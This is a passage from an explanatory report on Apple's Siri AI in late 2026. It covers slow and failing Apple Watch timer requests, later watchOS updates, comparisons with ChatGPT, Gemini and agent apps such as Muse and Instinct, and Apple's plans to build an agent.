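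Now most requests failed, and those that succeeded took about 20 seconds. Sometimes the Watch showed for a long time that it was busy before the request failed. At other times Siri told Pearson that his main device wasn't available, or something similar. He took this to mean his iPhone, which was in his pocket.

He had the same trouble on his iPhone 16 Pro. Siri either did nothing while he waited or eventually told him that it wasn't working.

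Hall's optimism therefore proved wrong for some users. It may have been right for Hall, since a fix can work with one combination of Watch, phone and network and fail with another. Busier servers after the public release may also have contributed. Others besides Pearson reported trouble. Mayo included Apple Watch users in the title of his September list of complaints, and podfeet and Persaud described Watch problems later in the autumn.

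| Report | Software or date | Result on the Watch |
|---|---|---|
| MacStories | Beta 3, July | Frequent failures; no timers at all |
| Hall | Betas in July and August | Timers at least 30 seconds late |
| Hall | Beta 8, early September | Problems apparently fixed |
| JanK | Beta 8, early September | Still slow on an Ultra 2 |
| Pearson | 24 September, after release | About 20 seconds, or failure |
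| podfeet | 30 October | Garage command takes 5 to 10 seconds |
| Persaud | 8 November | Sometimes no response |

The delays in the table get shorter over time, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the figures are estimates by different people, who used different devices for different tasks, such as opening a garage door or setting a timer.

### Why a short delay ruins a timer

The MacStories reviewer writes that Siri's results on the Watch could be slow, but he still found them useful. A 20-second wait can be acceptable when finding the answer by hand would take longer. To find that web address himself, he would have had to take out his phone, unlock it, open Messages and scroll back through a conversation with his wife.

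Setting a timer by hand takes perhaps 10 seconds, so a Siri request that takes 20 is useful only to someone whose hands are wet or full.

The delay also makes the timer wrong. If Siri starts counting only after processing the request, the timer goes off 20 seconds late, an error of 11% for a three-minute tea timer and 33% for a one-minute timer. Hall's advice to ask for less time would work if the delay were always the same, but a cook who subtracts 30 seconds and gets an instant reply will take the food out too early.

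Failures add much more to the wait. Pearson's "more often than not" could mean that 60% of attempts fail. At that rate, if attempts are independent and each takes 20 seconds, the wearer needs an average of 2.5 attempts, or 50 seconds, to start a timer. The real wait could be longer, because Pearson's failed requests sometimes dragged on before timing out.

The wearer also has to keep checking the screen to see whether a request worked. Someone who asks for a timer and turns back to the stove may not notice until much later that it never started. A failed search for a web address is obvious at once because the person is waiting for the answer.

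Siri gained one timer feature over the summer, the ability to extend a timer that is already running, which Chawake (2026) welcomed in *watchOS 27 finally lets Siri add time to your Apple Watch timer*. But if a timer has ten seconds left and Siri takes 20 to respond, the timer will go off before Siri can extend it.

### Possible causes

Pearson believes he lost the on-device handling that had made his timers fast. This fits the new dependence on the iPhone and would explain why a problem on the phone can now stop a timer on the Watch. It doesn't explain the 20 seconds, because the MacRumors reader's recipe request presumably also went through the phone, and Siri handled it from several rooms away. Something else must have been slow or broken in Pearson's case.

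A fault in the connection between the Watch and the phone would fit the message about an unavailable main device. The phone was in his pocket, so distance can't have been the cause, but the software that keeps the two devices in contact could have failed. The MacStories reviewer's iPhone didn't have the same bugs as his Watch, which also points to the Watch or its connection.

Pearson's iPhone did, however. If the phone couldn't complete a request he gave it directly, it was unlikely to complete one from the Watch. His trouble may therefore have started on the phone, on his network or on Apple's servers. It is uncertain whether a server fault could delay a timer, because All Things How and Wirth give conflicting accounts of what works without a network.

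A faster connection wouldn't fix some of the reported problems. Nacer reported that Siri refused to set a timer because the Clock app was supposedly not installed. Siri had received the request and replied, so a lost connection is an unlikely cause. Podfeet had to keep holding the crown after speaking, which resembles the MacStories reviewer's complaint that Siri stopped listening too soon.

Apple gave only one of these explanations, the dependence on a nearby iPhone. On its support page for when Siri doesn't respond on a Watch, Apple first tells users to check the Watch's internet connection. The page also covers watches as old as the Series 3, so it is general advice and not a diagnosis of Siri AI's faults.

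Two tests would narrow the possible causes. An owner could switch off the iPhone and ask the Watch for a timer. If the timer starts promptly, the Watch can still set one without the phone. A tester with two identical watches could pair one with an iPhone 15, which doesn't support Siri AI, and the other with an iPhone 15 Pro, then time the same commands on both. Repeating the commands directly on the 15 Pro would show how much of any delay comes from the phone.

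### Faster replies in watchOS 27.2

Apple released watchOS 27.2 on 26 October, six weeks after the first public version. Levytam (2026), in *watchOS 27.2 Release Notes*, reports that the release notes include faster responses. Chawake (2026), in *watchOS 27.2 makes Siri AI faster and smarter on Apple Watch*, also reported a faster assistant. Apple evidently thought that speed needed work, but speeding up successful requests wouldn't necessarily help with those that fail.

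*watchOS 27.2 available now for Apple Watch, here’s what’s new* (Christoffel, 2026) describes the update as largely about Siri AI. The update lets Siri use more sources, including voicemails, photos attached to messages and the names of people invited to calendar events. Christoffel tells readers to install iOS 27.2 on the phone first. A change on the phone could therefore make the Watch faster, so anyone measuring the improvement should record both the iOS and watchOS versions.

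The later reports don't show that the update solved the problem. Podfeet described the slow garage command four days after the release, and Persaud was still complaining about an unresponsive Watch on 8 November, but either could have been describing experiences from before the update. The next version, watchOS 27.2.1, followed in November, and MacRumors listed it as a release with security fixes.

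## Comparisons with rival AI agent apps

Two days after Apple released iOS 27, Hindustan Times' *Apple finally built a smarter Siri* (2026) judged that the company "still hasn't caught up in the AI race". It said two AI agent apps were drawing attention away from Siri: Muse, from Meta, and Instinct, from a smaller company.

Rival AI agent apps are ahead on jobs that Siri AI doesn't attempt, such as booking a trip. The few direct comparisons on simpler requests are mixed, and some favor Siri AI.

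### What the verdict compares

The Hindustan Times article is almost certainly a reprint. Bilanz's *Darum hinkt Apple im KI-Wettlauf noch immer hinterher* (2026), published in Switzerland on 29 September, has a German version of the same line under its headline and credits the text to Rolfe Winkler of the Wall Street Journal. The two articles therefore count as one journalist's opinion.

Winkler credits Siri AI with being able to hold a conversation, draft emails, search texts and photos, and answer complex queries, so Apple finally has a Siri that works like ChatGPT. But while Apple was building it, a new class of assistant appeared that can also book trips, fill in online forms, cancel appointments and file customer service complaints.

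He bases this case on a list of abilities and does not test Siri AI and an agent app on the same task. The list describes what each product is for, but not how often Instinct books the right flight.

Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) had reached a similar verdict in June, but it compared Siri AI with different rivals: agents that write code, search complex file structures and handle workplace tasks. Siri AI's lag in programming may not matter to someone who wants help with a dentist's appointment.

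### Four levels of task

A fair comparison has to specify which kind of request it covers. The table gives a rough judgment for each of four kinds in autumn 2026.

| Task | Example | Siri AI | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | How long is the flight to Lisbon? | Good on simple facts, sometimes slow | Better when the question needs reasoning |
| Find personal information | Which hotel did Anna recommend? | Often good, with gaps | Can be good if the user connects the right accounts |
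| Take one action in an app | Put the hotel in my calendar | Good if the developer has built the action | Depends on the access that the phone allows |
| Complete several steps unsupervised | Book the flight and the hotel | Not offered | The main purpose of agent apps |

*The New Siri AI*, Mayo's summer assessment, ranks the tasks Siri AI attempts in the same order, calling it strong at world knowledge, solid at personal context and competent at actions.

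Speed was still a weakness after the launch. In late October, Mendes (2026) wrote in *Apple is finally catching up with Siri* that the assistant was finally useful but could be "painfully slow" to answer even simple queries.

In a July test, Siri AI did worse than ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for longer tasks, at finding personal information. This is where Siri AI should have its biggest advantage, because Apple controls the phone that holds the data. Viticci wanted to know when his team had taken time off the previous summer, and an email in his Mail app had the answer. Siri AI found only a general mention of a colleague recharging after a break, while ChatGPT Work found the exact weeks in a minute. The test involved a single email and an early beta, but it shows that access to the data doesn't guarantee a better search.

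### Side-by-side tests

Graham Barlow tested Siri AI against ChatGPT in the first week after launch, giving Siri AI five jobs he normally gives to ChatGPT Voice, the spoken version of OpenAI's chatbot. In TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT*, published on 18 September, he says Siri AI was better than he expected and is changing how he uses AI.

Barlow had received Siri AI only the day before, and five jobs are too few to reveal occasional failures. His result is decent evidence that Siri AI can replace ChatGPT for some spoken requests, but he chose jobs for a voice chatbot, so it provides no evidence about agents.

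In *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, Singh (2026) expected Google's Gemini to win easily because of its head start. After a few weeks, Siri AI fit more naturally into Singh's daily routine because it linked more deeply with third-party apps, while Gemini still felt disconnected from the rest of the phone. Singh writes for Android Authority, which covers Google's phone software, so a bias toward Apple is unlikely. But the result depends on which apps a person uses.

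Persaud, by contrast, ranked Gemini higher because it responded more dependably. The two verdicts can both be right, because an assistant that works with more apps may also be one that more often fails to respond when someone speaks to it.

Other comparisons date from the beta period and are now mainly of historical interest. In June, Bhutani (2026) found Siri AI imperfect but impressive in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*. Later that month, Grabham (2026) put the same ten questions to Siri AI and Gemini in *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini*, then ran a similar test with ChatGPT in July for *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*. Using the same questions makes it fairer to compare answers, but doesn't test whether an assistant can complete a task.

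All of these tests compare Siri AI with ChatGPT or Gemini. None includes Instinct or Muse, so they can't confirm or refute what Winkler wrote about those two apps.

### Viticci's case for a simpler assistant

In July, Viticci argued in his MacStories essay that people who work with agents should judge Siri AI by a different standard. He spent his first couple of weeks with the beta trying to convince himself that it could replace Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then decided this was the wrong approach. Apple's models felt to him like models from two years earlier, and Siri AI couldn't carry out two actions in a row. When he asked it to get his latest screenshot and frame it with a shortcut, it picked the wrong screenshot and responded that it couldn't do both steps.

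Viticci thinks Apple was following its usual approach of starting with a simple product for everyone and adding power over the years, so that its products "trickle up" to demanding users. In his account, most people need only a good enough model for routine tasks, one they can reach from anywhere on the phone. OpenAI and Anthropic can't offer that because they don't have their own operating systems. He concluded that Siri AI could take casual users away from the free version of ChatGPT despite having weaker models.

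He supports this view with two examples from a trip to the Italian coast. When he pointed his camera at a ship, Siri AI identified it within about five seconds as the Palinuro, an Italian Navy training vessel. He estimates that taking a photo and uploading it to ChatGPT would have taken 20 to 30 seconds. On the way home, while looking at a route in Apple Maps, he told Siri he wanted fewer mountain roads. It suggested joining the motorway at Cassino and created a route he could open in Maps.

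Apple described its aim in much the same way. *Apple insists new Siri AI isn't a chatbot* (Spoonauer, 2026) reports that Federighi called Siri an "integral but conversational tool" rather than a separate chatbot.

The argument explains why Siri AI can't replace Codex, but not why it failed at ordinary phone tasks. In the same beta, Viticci asked for his overdue reminders and got a shortened list. When he objected, Siri apologized and then shortened the list again. He also doubted that a mass audience would be as easy to please as people in the industry assume. Ordinary users can tell whether an assistant is useful, and he worried that they would compare Siri AI with ChatGPT and decide that it offered too little and came too late.

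David Sparks, who writes about getting more out of Apple devices, takes a similar but more optimistic view in *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*. He says that what he does with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, is far beyond anything Siri can do. He connects Claude to many outside tools through MCP, a standard for giving language models access to other software and data. But he considers this too high a bar for Siri, which he says now gives solid answers from his messages and calendar after a decade of disappointments. Next, he wants other developers to let Siri do real work in their apps.

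Sparks and Viticci are both expert users who have spent time setting up agents. Their comparison shows what an enthusiast can do with Claude or Codex. An iPhone owner who has never connected a tool to either would see a smaller difference between those apps and Siri AI.

### A trip from emails to booking

Suppose someone is going to a wedding in Lisbon. The invitation is in Mail, and a friend called Anna has recommended a hotel by text.

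Siri AI can do much of the preparation. It can find the date and venue in the invitation and the hotel's name in Messages, then look up how far the hotel is from the venue. It can also add the wedding to the calendar and draft a message to Anna. The user asks for each of these separately and sees each result before going on.

Siri AI can't complete a booking because it can't press the buttons on a booking page. The user has to compare flights, enter the passenger's name, pick a room and pay. The new actions in the iOS 27.3 beta are mostly for Apple's own apps, so they don't help much with booking a flight.

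An agent app can then act on a request such as "Book my trip to the wedding" by searching for flights, filling in the forms and trying another hotel if Anna's is full. It needs access to the mailbox, a browser or travel account in which it can act for the user, and a way to pay. It also needs Anna's text, unless the user copies the hotel's name into the app.

| Stage | Siri AI | Agent app |
|---|---|---|
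| Find the date and hotel | Uses Mail and Messages through the phone's own index | Needs access to the mailbox and the text |
| Compare flights | Can look up information | Can search and choose |
| Enter details and pay | Leaves this to the user | Needs an account and a way to pay |
| Record the trip | Adds it to the calendar when asked | Needs access to the calendar |

Mistakes also do more harm at the later stages. If Siri AI reads the wrong date from the invitation, the user may notice before buying anything, but an agent that makes the same mistake may buy a ticket that the airline won't refund. Asking for approval before payment reduces this risk, though the user then has to check the details.

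Long tasks are also harder to complete, even for an assistant that is good at each step. If a booking has eight steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole booking succeeds only 66% of the time. To complete 95% of bookings, the agent would need to get each step right 99.4% of the time. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again could succeed more often.

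Success rates for different kinds of task are not comparable. An agent that completes two out of three bookings may be more reliable at each step than an assistant that gets nine out of ten lookups right, because a booking takes more steps. A proper test would give both products the same mailbox and the same ten trips to book, then count the correct bookings and the times a person had to step in.

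### Access, privacy and convenience

The investment research firm Sacra argues in *Preinstalled Siri Reduces Third-Party Access* that Siri AI's competition with Instinct is less about models than about distribution and trust. If the Siri already on the phone can handle the most common jobs, people have less reason to give another company broad access to their inboxes, chats and screen recordings.

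This depends on Siri becoming able to read the screen and trigger actions reliably. The autumn complaints about unsent Telegram messages and missing lights suggest that it was not yet reliable enough. Apple also decides how much access rivals get on an iPhone, which is the subject of its dispute with the EU. Users benefit from the advantage either way, but it is weak evidence of whose assistant is better designed.

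Privacy is a good reason for some people to avoid a particular agent. *5 AI apps you should use instead of Meta Muse* (Singh, 2026) cites Meta's past privacy lapses and recommends alternatives, including Anthropic's Claude Cowork. This objection applies more to Meta than to agents in general, and it doesn't make Siri AI any more capable. A user who won't trust any agent with a credit card has to book a trip by hand.

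Siri AI is more convenient for short requests. Mayo turns to it first for trivia because it is easier to open than ChatGPT, though a slow reply can cancel out the time saved. For larger jobs, agents may be more convenient because they can offer help before anyone asks. Siegler thinks this solves a "blank page" problem, in which people don't know what to ask an assistant to do (*The AI Assistant Wars*, 2026). Siri AI also offers a little unprompted help, as when it showed podfeet a hotel confirmation number during a call.

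Agents have their own faults. Siegler had so many running in the background while recording a podcast that his computer was "on the verge of melting down". TMTPost's *从Siri到Muse，我们如何一步步把生活交给AI*, a Chinese essay from October, argues that Muse and similar apps still need to become more reliable, safer and cheaper. In June, Hardawar's *I'm glad Apple isn't hyping up agentic AI (yet)* (2026) praised Apple for concentrating on usable features instead.

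The verdict still holds after these replies, but more narrowly. Siri AI was clearly behind at unsupervised tasks because it didn't offer them. It also seems to have been worse than ChatGPT at hard questions. It was probably better than most rivals at single actions in supported iPhone apps, which matters more to someone who sets reminders every day than to someone who books a lot of travel.

### Apple's plans for an agent

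Apple treats agents as a next step. In November, AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported that John Ternus, Apple's new chief executive, wants Siri AI to have agentic tools, but only once Apple is sure users understand the risks. Pandey's *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent* (2026) found job listings for a personal agent that would compete with Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

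Apple already has some narrower forms of automation. It says on its feature page that users can describe a daily task and the Shortcuts app will build an automation that connects actions across apps. It also promises a future update that will let the Passwords app change weak passwords for users. These features are useful for predictable jobs, but neither would find another hotel when Anna's hotel is full.

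Reports differ slightly on when Apple might release a full agent. Chawake (2026), in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast*, gives 2027 as the earliest date and says that Ternus is pressing engineers to speed up. Faisal (2026), in *Apple Rolls Out Siri AI Across Eight Apps*, cites Bloomberg's Mark Gurman for late 2027 at the earliest. Faisal's article is a weak source, since it dates Siri AI's arrival in Mail and Messages to 23 November, although people had been using it there since September. Its date for the agent is still compatible with Chawake's. Chawake (2026), in *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*, warns that Apple's slow release cycle could leave Siri trailing. If Gurman is right, Instinct and Muse will have had more than a year to improve before Apple's agent appears.
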